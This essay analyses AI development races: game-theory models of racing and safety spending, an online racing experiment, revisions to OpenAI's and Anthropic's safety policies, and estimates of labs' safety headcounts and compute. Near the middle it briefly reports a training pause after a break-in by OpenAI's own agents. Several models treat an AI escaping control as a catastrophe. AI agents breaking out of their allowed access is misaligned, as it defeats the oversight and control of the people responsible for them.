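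In both models, one developer would be safer than two. With more than two developers, the 2026 model probably fits AI better, because safety uses up resources in that model, whereas in Polborn's earlier model it only reduces a developer's strength. The earlier model also leaves out any dangers that additional firms might add. Still, its point about the most reckless competitor is a serious concern for developers that hope to make the industry safer by being careful themselves.

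Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that achieving AGI has a positive expected value for a firm only when the number of firms in the market is below a critical level. Above that level, firms race even though the expected value is negative. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose AGI is worth 100 to the firm that builds it and every firm loses 100 if doom occurs. With few firms and a 30 percent chance of doom, the expected value of achieving AGI is 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 100 = 40. With six firms and a 60 percent chance, it is −20.

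If one of the six stopped while the other five carried on and the danger stayed at 60 percent, its expected payoff would be −60. If it kept racing, it would also have a one-in-six chance of being the winner, so its expected payoff would be −60 + (0.4 × 100)/6, or about −53. Dziuda explains in an article from UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she works, that a catastrophe hits firms whether or not they took part, so they may as well take part and hope to win. The reasoning is much like that of Tan's "suicide region", but here the number of competitors helps determine whether firms end up in that region.

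In this example, the firm would do better to stop if its departure lowered the chance of doom by more than about seven percentage points. A reduction that large is plausible for a leading developer but much less so for a small one. A company that says its absence would change nothing is making a factual claim about its own importance, and that claim may conflict with what it tells investors.

Giving every firm more compute always brings AGI sooner, but its effect on the chance of doom depends on whether the market is above or below the critical size. In a market with few firms, doom becomes less likely because developers can spend on safety as well as speed, while in a crowded market it becomes more likely. A plausible reason for the difference is that firms in the smaller market expect to gain from AGI and so have more to protect. Limits on chips would delay AGI in both markets but could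 make it more dangerous in the smaller one. Nobody knows whether the current market is above or below the critical size, since that depends on how developers value AGI and how likely doom is.

The model also suggests how AI companies could be sincere when they ask for regulation while investing billions, which some people doubt. Bueno de Mesquita says that firms may want common rules for selfish reasons, because such rules relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up. Regulatory capture, which Sacks suspected, would also be a selfish motive, but a rule that restricted the leading companies as much as everyone else would be easier to explain as an attempt to escape a race than as capture.

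### Eighteen months or sixty-nine

Gan estimates how much faster competing developers go than they would under a common rule. In the model, developers race towards AI that surpasses human scientists. Compute doubles every six months, and because better AI helps with research, a given amount of compute produces progress ten times as fast at the end as at the start. At full speed, developers take about 15 months to get halfway and only three more to finish, and three-quarters of the danger comes in those last three months.

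The danger at any moment is

[h + k × (speed of progress)] × e^(−S).

Here h is the danger of having models of a given ability in use, k is the danger of training more capable ones, and S is accumulated safety knowledge. A year of safety research using 5 percent of compute cuts all later danger by about 64 percent. Developers who slow down therefore reach each level of ability with more safety knowledge, but they also spend longer at each level, exposed to the danger of the models they already have.

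Developers keep slowing down as long as another month of delay reduces the total hazard enough to justify the wait. Under a shared rule, a reduction of 0.25 percent a month is enough, because waiting only delays the rewards. When three developers choose separately, each counts only a third of the hazard that its own speed adds, so the required reduction triples to 0.75 percent. Waiting also makes a racing developer less likely to win the prize, which raises the requirement by another 7.5 percentage points, to about 8.3 percent.

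| | Compute spent on capability research | Months to finish | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers race | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Contest only | 3.1% | 37 | 33% |
| Hazard externality only | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

(The 37 months come from applying Gan's formula for arrival dates to the research share.)

A common rule lowers the chance of catastrophe by 69 percentage points. Removing the contest alone achieves 63 of those, or 91 percent of the reduction. But removing the hazard externality first lowers the chance to 33 percent, and removing the contest then accounts for only 39 percent of the total reduction. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65 percent. Gan repeats the calculation with a 25 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed. The contest's share is then 69 percent if it is removed first and 20 percent if it is removed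 second, an average of 44 percent.

These figures are estimates and assumptions, not measurements of real companies. The 75 percent, the 18 months and the three developers all come from the AI Futures Project's scenario. Gan derives the effectiveness of safety research from the Project's judgement that strict government limits on risk would cut the chance of catastrophe to about 40 percent. Gan also assumes that safety gets 5 percent of compute and that the prize is half of the industry's value.

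The strength of the contest matters most, and Gan has no data on it. Gan assumes that racing developers put 50 percent of their compute into capability research, then sets the strength of the contest to produce that share. With the chosen value, a developer a year ahead of two equal rivals wins the prize 55 percent of the time, which sounds reasonable. But setting the value this way attributes to the contest all the hurry that discounting and the hazard externality can't explain, even if some of it has another cause, such as developers thinking that the danger is small.

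The contest's share, when counted first, shrinks as the assumed chance of catastrophe falls, from 69 percent at a 25 percent chance to 58 percent at 20 percent and 35 percent at 15 percent. Below about 11.8 percent it disappears, because developers would put at least half of their compute into capability research even with no prize to win. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers whose median estimates of the risk are between 5 and 10 percent. Those surveys didn't ask about a full-speed takeoff, which should be more dangerous than the average future. Still, if a developer's leaders privately agreed with the median researcher, its haste could be explained without a rival.

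It also fails if the full-speed period is shorter than about 13 months. The same danger is then spread over fewer months, so each month with a dangerous model in use is more dangerous, and developers have more reason to get through the period quickly. In that case, developers don't settle on 50 percent at any strength of contest. If Gan instead keeps the strength from the 18-month version, they put 95 percent into research, which is all that remains after safety.

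The 69-month figure also assumes an odd form of restraint. Compute would grow about 2,900-fold over that period, so 0.06 percent of it at the end would exceed a developer's entire supply at the start. Developers would have to pay for this growth while barely improving their products. If the rule could delay the finish by at most a year, developers would take 30 months and the chance of catastrophe would be 47 percent. This is a more believable estimate of what a common rule might achieve under Gan's other assumptions, and it is still much lower than 75 percent.

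In Gan's model, adding developers makes the race worse. With two developers, each puts 11 percent of its compute into capability research, and the chance of catastrophe is 53 percent. With four, the share rises to 95 percent and the chance of catastrophe to 81 percent. This result agrees with that of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, although the set-up differs because each new developer in Gan's model brings its own compute. If each developer also adds its own danger, developers may put a smaller share of compute into capability research as their number grows, but the total risk still rises from one developer to five in every case Gan tries.

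In the model, developers would also slow down to the pace of the common rule if they all published their capability findings immediately. Nobody could get ahead, so there would be no contest. Each developer's research would also advance everyone's models, so each would bear all the danger it added. But actual open-source releases come late and are incomplete, and foreign rivals can read them too.

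### Whether safety sells

All these models assume that a firm must give up speed to gain safety, which is wrong for many kinds of failure. An AI assistant that deletes its users' files, for example, is both unsafe and a bad product. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that fierce competition should lead AI companies to invest heavily in preventing many types of accident, and that such spending is hard to separate from improving the product. According to the paper, companies mainly neglect research on rare catastrophes. It cites as evidence a growing number of reports that leading firms rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities.

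In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he thinks a responsible company can start a "Race to the Top" in which competitors copy its good practices. When someone accepts a job at Anthropic because of one of these practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few candidates have done this, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He says customers and the media have sometimes had a similar effect. Other companies can also adopt the safety techniques that Anthropic publishes.

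In Ray's terms, Amodei is trying to move the industry to the doubly stable case, where safety brings an advantage and outsiders can recognise it. The mechanism is believable for things recruits can see, such as a published policy, but they can't easily see how much compute a company spends on safety or whether it cut a test short. Ray notes that a company can get recruits, partners and public support merely by seeming safe. The evidence for how well the mechanism works comes from Amodei himself, and he doesn't name the practices or the companies that adopted them.

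In the two-firm example, each percentage point of compute that a firm moves into capabilities earns it 0.16. Suppose that moving a point into safety also won customers from the rival. That gain would have to be 0.12, three-quarters as much, to bring both firms from 20 percent safety to the 80 percent they would jointly prefer. A smaller gain would raise safety, but not to 80 percent. Anthropic's reliance on models less than six months old suggests that customers pay a great deal for progress, but no comparable figure exists for what they pay for safety.

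Amodei calls the commercial race to the bottom "very real". He also admits that the Race to the Top works best for the leading company, while staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. A company could therefore raise its rivals' standards and still leave them less time to meet those standards. In the same essay, he proposes laws that would limit the speed of development. Such laws would hardly be necessary if reputation were enough.

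Reputation works even less well when the harm is hard for customers to notice or falls on other people. *The AI Risk Spectrum* gives the example of recommendation algorithms, where healthy competition did not stop addictive content from spreading.

Competition can also make firms too cautious. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) studies two firms that each decide whether to release a possibly unsafe product now or test it first. The first to release gets a larger market share, but a firm that waits can learn from its rival's experience. If being first is valuable enough, both may release too early, sometimes only because each expects the other to. If testing reveals little and the products are very similar, each may instead wait for the other to go first, even when both would gain if both released immediately.

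As the product becomes more likely to be unsafe, the firms in this model go from releasing too early to releasing too little. When the risk is high enough, both test before releasing, as they would if they decided together. This result is far more reassuring than one in which firms race to their own destruction. The difference probably arises because Choi and colleagues assume that a firm can withdraw an unsafe product before it does further harm, and that a firm that stayed out of the market owes nothing for its rival's mistake. These assumptions fit a faulty chatbot much better than an AI that has escaped control.

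Choi and colleagues also find that a firm should not always pay for all the harm it causes, because it doesn't receive all the benefits. If customers gain $3 for every $1 the firm earns in profit, the firm receives a quarter of the total benefit and should pay for a quarter of the harm. With more liability, it would hold back products that society would be better off having. But even the right amount of liability only aligns the two firms' joint interest with society's. Each firm still wants to be first, so Choi and colleagues think direct regulation may also be needed.

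Tan argues that liability can deter even a catastrophe that would leave no courts to award damages. Small and large failures have the same underlying cause, so a developer about to release an AI doesn't know whether a failure would be survivable. If it holds back the release for fear of paying for a survivable failure, it also avoids the catastrophe the release might have caused.

The damages would have to be very large, though. In the earlier example of Tan's argument, leading was worth 10 more than following, and the AI had a 20 percent chance of escaping control. If half of these failures were survivable, damages would have to be 100 to cancel the leader's advantage, since 0.2 × 0.5 × 100 = 10. That is four times the 25 that a working AGI was worth in the example. A developer would go bankrupt long before paying that much, and it would have little reason to worry about the part it couldn't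 pay unless the law required it to be insured before release.

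## How people and companies behave under competitive pressure

Models of racing show what competitors would do if they calculated correctly and cared only about the payoffs in the model. Real people may be more careful or more reckless than the models predict, and companies also have to think about their staff, customers and reputations. The evidence on actual behaviour comes mainly from a recent experiment and from what AI companies have written and done.

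### A race between strangers

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paid volunteers to race against each other online. Their main analysis covers 338 people in 172 pairs. Each player ran an imaginary company and chose in every round between Safe development, which moved the company one step forward, and Unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps. A race lasted at least five rounds and had a 20 percent chance of ending after the fifth round and each later one, which gives an average of nine rounds.

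Choosing Unsafe also earned more points in each round. It earned 2.4 points against a rival who chose Safe and 2 against one who chose Unsafe, while choosing Safe earned 1 and 0.6, respectively. But the largest reward was 100 points for whoever had gone furthest, or 50 each in a tie.

Only players who won or tied the race risked a setback, which wiped out everything they had earned in it. The chance of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60 percent, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30 percent chance of losing those earnings.

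These rules make it very tempting to be slightly less careful than a rival. The table shows the points a player could expect to earn in a nine-round race.

| What happens | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always choose Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Both always choose Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| The player chooses Unsafe once, the rival never does | 109 | 103 | 99 |

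A player who chooses Unsafe just once wins the whole prize against a rival who always plays Safe, and the value of that choice hardly changes with the maximum risk. But when the maximum risk is 60 or 90 percent, two players who always choose Unsafe do far worse than two who always choose Safe. At 10 percent they do slightly better, so each player's incentive to choose Unsafe doesn't conflict with their shared interest.

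Players chose Unsafe about 56 percent of the time whether the maximum risk was 60 or 90 percent. Before collecting any data, Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that players would be more careful at the higher risk. They had also predicted that a person's general taste for risk, which they measured with a choice among six gambles, would affect how often that person chose Unsafe, but the choice of gamble did not help predict how players would race.

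The researchers later added the group with a maximum risk of 10 percent, which chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time. This rate can't be clearly attributed to the lower risk, because the level of risk had no clear effect once the researchers allowed for nationality and other differences between players. They had recruited this group separately, and 69 percent of it came from South Africa, compared with 23 and 43 percent of the other two groups.

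The more interesting findings are less reliable because they came from looking through the data afterwards, and anyone who looks for enough patterns will find some by chance. Players tended to copy each other. The odds that a player would choose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just chosen it. A player who would otherwise have picked Unsafe half the time would pick it about 70 percent of the time after the rival did.

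The evidence is weaker for the finding in the paper's title, that falling behind leads people to choose Unsafe. After rounds in which both players had chosen Safe, each step of lead reduced the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. This estimate is barely statistically significant, and it loses significance if the analysis leaves out what players did in the first round. After choosing Unsafe themselves, however, players who were ahead were slightly more likely to choose it again. In the analysis the researchers planned in advance, neither the effect of copying nor that of race position is quite significant.

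Copying is the more believable of the two, because players in repeated prisoner's dilemma experiments often copy each other. The rules also gave a player who was behind an unusually good reason to gamble, since losers couldn't suffer a setback.

Fernández Domingos and Han then built a model in which players tend to adopt whichever strategy earns more. At 10 percent risk, always choosing Unsafe does best. At 60 percent, the best strategy is to start Unsafe and then copy the rival, and at 90 percent it is to start Safe and then copy the rival. The model roughly reproduces how the three groups behaved, but the researchers designed it after seeing the results, so the match is a weak test of the model.

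The experiment is seriously limited as evidence about AI developers because every player had a rival. Without a comparison group that developed its technology alone, it can't show how much of the risk-taking came from competition. Players may have taken some of the risks because choosing Unsafe earned 1.4 points more per round, even apart from the prize.

The risk was also private, in that a setback hurt only the player who had taken it. The experiment therefore includes the contest for the prize but leaves out the hazard externality, which is the danger that real developers pose to other people. That difference should make developers less careful than the players if they are selfish, and more careful if they are conscientious.

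The prize was worth £2. A company with billions at stake might think harder about the danger or feel more pressure to keep up, so the small stakes could bias the result in either direction. Players also saw their exact risk on the screen, whereas developers have to guess theirs. The game is an even worse guide to states, which can fear attack as well as defeat in a race. Still, the game gives some reason to think that one competitor's haste can make another hurry, even when neither is very willing to take risks, and two AI companies have put a similar reaction in writing.

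### Promises that depend on rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the company's plan for handling models that could cause severe harm, for instance through biological or chemical weapons. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, which announced the April 2025 revision, OpenAI says it "may adjust" its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

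OpenAI said it would make such an adjustment only after confirming that the risks had changed, publicly admitting the adjustment, and checking that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause still drew criticism.

The argument makes some sense for misuse. If terrorists can already get help from a rival's unguarded model, OpenAI protects few people by blocking the same help from its own. The argument doesn't work for loss of control, because an AI that escapes from OpenAI adds to the danger whatever other companies have released. The clause is good evidence that OpenAI wanted room to respond to less careful competitors, but weak evidence that competition has reduced safety, since it covers only what the company might do.

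Anthropic went further and gave up an existing promise. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, called for stricter safeguards as models became more dangerous. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original commitment to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company couldn't keep up with its own safety procedures. The pause would have covered both development and deployment, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

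In February 2026 Anthropic replaced this with a policy that separates what it will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) attributes the change to a "collective action problem". If one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research.

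Anthropic's public statements were similar. An executive told TIME that it didn't make sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation in a statement to Business Insider.

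This is strong evidence that competition influenced the company, because a developer that markets itself as careful has little to gain from admitting it. But Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". It dropped the promise because of what rivals might do later, as a state in Jervis's security dilemma arms against what its neighbour might do.

Competition may also be a more flattering explanation than the alternatives. The blogger Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, who also writes as thezvi, thinks Anthropic has basically given up on hard commitments and will now rely on arguments that seem reasonable to itself. (He gives it credit for doing so openly.)

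Anthropic had loosened its commitments before without blaming rivals. In 2023 it promised to define its fourth level of safeguards by the time its models needed the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that the company released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with third-level protections but without fully defining the fourth level. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated", and Anthropic later pointed out that its newer policy did specify which capabilities would trigger the fourth level. In its 2026 policy, the company adds that fixed lists of safeguards for future models had proved too rigid. So Anthropic might have made part of the revision even without competitors.

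The new policy is partly a retreat, but it also requires Anthropic to publish regular reports on its models' risks. Its promises to delay now depend on rivals' progress and precautions. They apply to models that could replace all of the company's researchers and engineers, or that speed up AI progress dramatically. If Anthropic has such a model and no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If all competitors with such models have contained the risk, Anthropic will match or exceed their precautions and delay if it has to.

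In the models from earlier sections, restraint makes sense in roughly those situations, when a leader has time to spare or players in a stag hunt trust each other. Anthropic makes no firm promise in the policy to delay when a close competitor is careless, though it says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too.

### Less time for testing

Reports of shorter testing are harder to interpret. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* mentions reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since releasing GPT-4 in 2023. Brundage similarly describes outside experts getting days or weeks to test a model, when companies had once taken months.

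OpenAI's revised framework combines automated tests with in-depth reviews, so better tools may explain some of the time saved. Competition grew over the same period, but so did the company's experience of testing its models. Without knowing what OpenAI stopped doing, outsiders can't tell whether it became more efficient or less careful.

Anthropic gave a reason unrelated to competition when it made its own assessments less frequent. In October 2024 it changed its policy so that a comprehensive assessment would be triggered by six months' worth of improvements to a trained model, instead of three, or by a large enough increase in the computing behind it. Anthropic explained that the shorter interval had forced its teams to test often instead of more thoroughly. This is plausible, so less frequent testing is poor evidence of a race unless someone also knows how good the tests were.

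The greater worry is that testing and safeguards may not keep up as AI does more of the work of building its successors. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic conceded in the filing that new models might develop too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them. Companies list remote risks in such filings to protect themselves from lawsuits, so this doesn't show that Anthropic has skipped any tests.

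### Restraint at a cost

Competition leaves AI developers some room for restraint. In 2026, Anthropic held back a finished model that it could have sold. *“I take responsibility”: Amodei defends Anthropic’s race to the top* (Constantin, 2026) reports on a list Amodei published of nine decisions that he says hurt the company commercially but made AI safer.

Anthropic's biggest sacrifice was probably its decision to hold back Mythos, a class of models that are unusually good at hacking. It had the first of them in February but didn't release them generally until June, when it had stronger safeguards against hacking. Until then it let only a small group of partners use them, for cyber defence. Mint's *Anthropic's over-autonomy problem* puts the group at a few dozen organisations. Amodei thinks the company "likely sacrificed a significant chunk" of a several-month lead. He also says that Anthropic's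 biological safeguards are so strict that rivals use them as a selling point against it.

Amodei was replying to Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, whose own list included Anthropic's deals for $500 billion of compute and its decision to drop the promise to pause. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, accepts that the decisions on Amodei's list came at substantial cost, but thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them.

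Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos while customers waited, according to Mint. The company gave up sales but could presumably still use Mythos in its own research. It was also ahead, and in the model by Roussel and colleagues, a leader has more reason to pause than a developer that is behind. The case shows that a leading developer can delay a release by a few months, but it is weaker evidence about whether a company that was behind would do the same.

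Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers that June to comply with Commerce Department export restrictions on the two models, as Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports. The withdrawal is therefore not an example of voluntary restraint.

In late September 2026, OpenAI also stopped the planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns, according to Dagens PS's *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller*, which cites the Wall Street Journal and the Financial Times. This decision was more voluntary than OpenAI's two-week training pause in July, which followed a break-in by its own agents.

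Anthropic meanwhile kept releasing models. On September 22, ten days after Amodei called for a slower pace, it launched Opus 5.5, which Dagens PS, citing Reuters, describes as a response to the success of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic said its call for pacing was mostly about models that could fully automate AI research, which it expected to be possible soon. *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) reports that the company told investors it could stay at the frontier only by releasing new models in a steady, overlapping stream.

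In November Anthropic held back at an earlier stage, where a delay means losing more than sales. It postponed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Amodei said the company would use the time to improve its security and the model's alignment, and that no particular incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks "substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic also said it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capability research.

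Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or can check when training starts. Anthropic's October filing had also listed a delay of more than a month among the risks to investors, and the company kept releasing products. Even so, the writer believes Anthropic did postpone something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

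That is probably right, and it complicates thezvi's conclusion from the same filing that Anthropic would not pace itself alone. The company seems willing to accept a delay of some weeks on its own but wants rivals to join any longer one.

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day Amodei announced the delay. The rise is weak evidence that investors expected the delay to cost little, because they could already have read in the filing about a delay, and index funds had to buy the shares that day because MSCI was adding them to its global indexes. Sales will be a better test. Nearly a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in 2025 came from two customers, Dagens PS reports, and many of its largest customers have no long contracts, so they could leave quickly if a rival released a better model first.

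## How large the safety share is

The numbers of people and chips that a developer assigns to safety in an ordinary month would be better evidence of its priorities than a decision to delay a model, which makes the news partly because it is unusual. But developers publish very little about these numbers. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) tracks an index of how open companies are about their models. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025, with major gaps in what companies disclose about compute.

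Outsiders have had to estimate the safety share from job titles, publications, leaks and filings to investors. These sources measure different things, so the estimates can't be averaged into one figure.

### Staff

The most direct estimate comes from *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (Olson, March 2026). The leading developers declined to tell Olson how many of their staff worked on safety, so she asked Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, to find out. It searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles, and identified 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. That was about 3.4 percent of the four companies' combined staff of more than 11,000.

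The count could be wrong in either direction. According to Mint, which also ran Olson's column, Glass.ai looked at people with vague titles such as "member of technical staff", fellows on temporary contracts and even outsiders who earn bounties for reporting bugs. It counted security as safety work, along with efforts to keep chatbots from sending users into psychosis. But it must have missed people who don't describe their work online.

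OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all said the estimates were too low. Anthropic objected that safety was part of every key team's work and "not siloed into one function", and that the figure of 119 for its staff left out many "people whose day job is reducing risks from advanced AI". Anthropic may well be right, but if it can describe these people so precisely, it could presumably count them, and all three companies declined to give a number. Even if Glass.ai had missed two out of every three safety workers, the share would be only about 10 percent.

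The share depends heavily on the date of the headcount, because these companies grow so fast. Dubach's *Two Anthropics* puts Anthropic's headcount at about 2,500 in late 2025, and thezvi cites the company's filing for a figure of about 5,300 in September 2026. The 119 people would be 4.8 percent of the earlier headcount and 2.2 percent of the later one. If Anthropic hired at a steady rate in between, it had roughly 3,400 employees when Glass.ai did its count, and the share was 3.5 percent. That is close to the average for all four companies, which is surprising because Anthropic markets itself on safety more heavily than the others do.

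A small headcount doesn't prove that little gets done. At Google DeepMind, which has a workforce of about 4,000, the core team behind the protein-folding research that won its chief executive a Nobel Prize had about a dozen people. But a small team needs resources, and a headcount doesn't show how many chips the team can use.

### Publications

Finke (2026), in *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, tried to measure safety's share of research instead. He collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index, then used one of Google's Gemini models to classify each by title as safety, capabilities or something else. The safety share had been rising at OpenAI and had risen slightly at Google DeepMind. It had fallen steadily at Anthropic, which Finke called the biggest surprise in the data.

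Anthropic's decline may be partly an artefact. Readers of Finke's post pointed out that Anthropic publishes much of its safety research on a separate alignment site, which he hadn't searched. Finke suggested that the safety research might have continued as before while the product teams published more. Google DeepMind's safety share looks smaller because it also publishes a lot of science that has little to do with chatbots.

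The most damaging objection to Finke's count is that developers are often willing to publish safety work but rarely publish research that would help a competitor improve its models. Suppose 10 of a developer's 100 research projects are about safety. If it publishes eight of those and 12 of the other 90, safety makes up 40 percent of its publications but only 10 percent of its research. A change in what the company kept secret would also look like a change in its priorities. The count is therefore poor evidence of how the three companies divide their effort, though it is a fair record of what they chose to publish.

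An older Georgetown University study, which also covered academic research, found that only 2 percent of AI research was about safety, Semafor reported. The share was 5 percent among 172,621 papers by American authors from 2017 to 2021, and 1 percent among Chinese papers. The study defined safety broadly, including subjects such as bias, so the share devoted to loss of control or misuse must have been smaller. The number of safety papers more than quadrupled between 2017 and 2022.

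These numbers mostly describe the period before ChatGPT, when companies published more of their work, and OpenAI did not appear among the major contributors. The 2 percent figure is therefore not a sound estimate of today's safety share, especially as a share of spending.

### OpenAI's 20 percent

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI far more capable than themselves. The company promised this effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years".

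The team never got close to 20 percent, according to about half a dozen people who knew its work and spoke to Kahn (2024) for *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous*. OpenAI divided up its chips every quarter and let researchers ask for more in between. Executives routinely turned down the team's requests, even though the team was far below 20 percent, and the shortage held up its more ambitious ideas. In May 2024 both of the team's leaders resigned, and OpenAI disbanded the remaining team of about 25 people.

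Kahn's sources were anonymous and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions, but others said much the same under their own names. Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, wrote when he left that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Saunders (2024), a former OpenAI employee, told the United States Senate that the team's leaders and many key researchers had resigned after struggling to get the resources they needed. The team probably received much less than 20 percent.

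It is less clear whether OpenAI broke its promise, because the promise was vague. One of Kahn's sources said nobody told the team how to calculate the 20 percent. It could have meant 20 percent in each of the four years or 5 percent a year. It could also have meant 1 or 2 percent for three years and most of the compute in the fourth, which doesn't end until July 2027.

OpenAI's promise also covered only a share of the compute it had "secured to date", and its fleet grew more than ninefold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025. If OpenAI had secured roughly what it was using at the end of 2023, 20 percent of that was only 2.1 percent of the fleet at the end of 2025, or about 0.5 percent if the promise is read as 5 percent a year. Both figures would be higher if "secured" included chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received. So OpenAI could have kept its promise in full and still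 have been giving safety a tiny share of its compute by 2025.

In a 2024 letter published by Senator Schatz's office, a group of senators asked OpenAI whether it would keep the promise and, if not, what percentage of its computing it was giving to safety. OpenAI replied that it would uphold the 20 percent over multiple years, and Altman added that this meant safety efforts "across the entire company", NDTV reported. Altman was partly right, since the 2023 announcement had expected several teams to contribute. But the announcement was about controlling superintelligent AI, while "safety efforts" can include making current chatbots more polite, so OpenAI made the pledge much easier to meet by widening its purpose.

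### What the filings add

Securities filings are the best new source on compute. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* calculates from Anthropic's filing that the company spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. Serving paying customers took $2.38 billion of this, and free access to its models took at most another $640 million. That leaves at least $5.93 billion for training, research and Anthropic's own use of its models.

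The filing doesn't give the amount that went to safety. Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and doesn't explain how it divides that resource. The $5.93 billion would also include non-research uses, such as a salesperson using the company's chatbot to draft an email.

Spending on research compute differs widely between developers. Denain and Wu put it at about $5 billion for OpenAI in 2024, and at $216 million for Z.ai and $141 million for MiniMax over slightly later 12-month periods. If each gave 5 percent of that to safety, OpenAI would spend $250 million and MiniMax $7 million. A small developer can copy published safety methods without paying for the research behind them, but it still has to test its own models. An equal safety share could therefore leave it much less able to do that testing than a large developer.

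### Public and charitable money

Governments also pay for some safety work. The British government gave its AI Security Institute, which tests the most capable models, £240 million in 2025. The institute's annual budget is about £66 million, or roughly $90 million, which makes it the best-funded agency of its kind in the world, according to a column in Mint. The institute's American counterpart gets $10 million a year.

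Anthropic spent an average of $49 million a day on compute in the first half of 2026. At that rate, the British institute's budget would last less than two days and the American institute's about five hours. This comparison exaggerates how neglected the work is, because testing a finished model costs far less than building one. It would be fairer to compare the institutes' budgets with what developers spend on their own safety testing, or with what the two governments spend on acquiring AI. The two institutes are easier to compare with each other. The United States has most of the leading developers but spends about a ninth as much on its testing agency as Britain does.

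Charitable donors probably contribute more than both institutes combined. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, estimates Western philanthropy for AI safety at $250 million to $600 million a year. It expects well over $1 billion the following year, as shareholders in Anthropic and OpenAI become able to donate. That would tie the funding of independent safety research to the success of the companies it studies.

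### Why independent safety work in China has little money

Forbes counts 539 billionaires in China, and one or two of them could fund a sizeable community of safety researchers. None has done so, which ChinaTalk attributes more to the legal structure of Chinese philanthropy than to a lack of concern about AI.

China's 2016 Charity Law puts charitable work under the leadership of the Communist Party, which welcomes private money for schools and hospitals but is wary of groups that set their own agenda. Donors have responded accordingly, giving 62 percent of donations to health and education in 2023 and around 10 percent to scientific research. Donations totaled roughly $21 billion, compared with $557 billion in the United States.

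China's Overseas NGO Law requires foreign nonprofits to register an office or work through an approved Chinese partner, under the supervision of the security authorities. A Western foundation therefore can't simply send money to safety researchers in Beijing, even if Chinese officials agree with it about the risks. Before the law, many Chinese nonprofits got 80 to 90 percent of their money from abroad, but within a few years they were getting about that share from inside China.

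Most of the remaining work takes place in state-backed institutions with broader purposes. Shanghai AI Lab has a dedicated safety programme and produces about a tenth of the papers in a database of Chinese frontier safety research, but it also builds its own family of models. China's counterpart to the British institute started in February 2025. It is a network of people who already worked at universities and other institutions, and it has no separate budget to compare with Britain's £66 million.

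This explains why a Chinese graduate who worries about AI has few places to work, but it doesn't show that China as a whole gives safety a smaller share than the United States does. Nobody has published what the state-backed laboratories or the Chinese developers spend on safety. The Georgetown figures showed a large gap in papers, but they are several years old.

### What counts as safety work

Every figure above depends on what counts as safety, and other safety work besides training on human ratings also helps sales. Under the heading "Safety leads to sales", Fortune links two of Anthropic's main research interests, alignment and interpretability, to what businesses want. Interpretability means looking inside a model to find out why it produces a particular answer. A bank that wants a reliable assistant will pay for progress in both areas.

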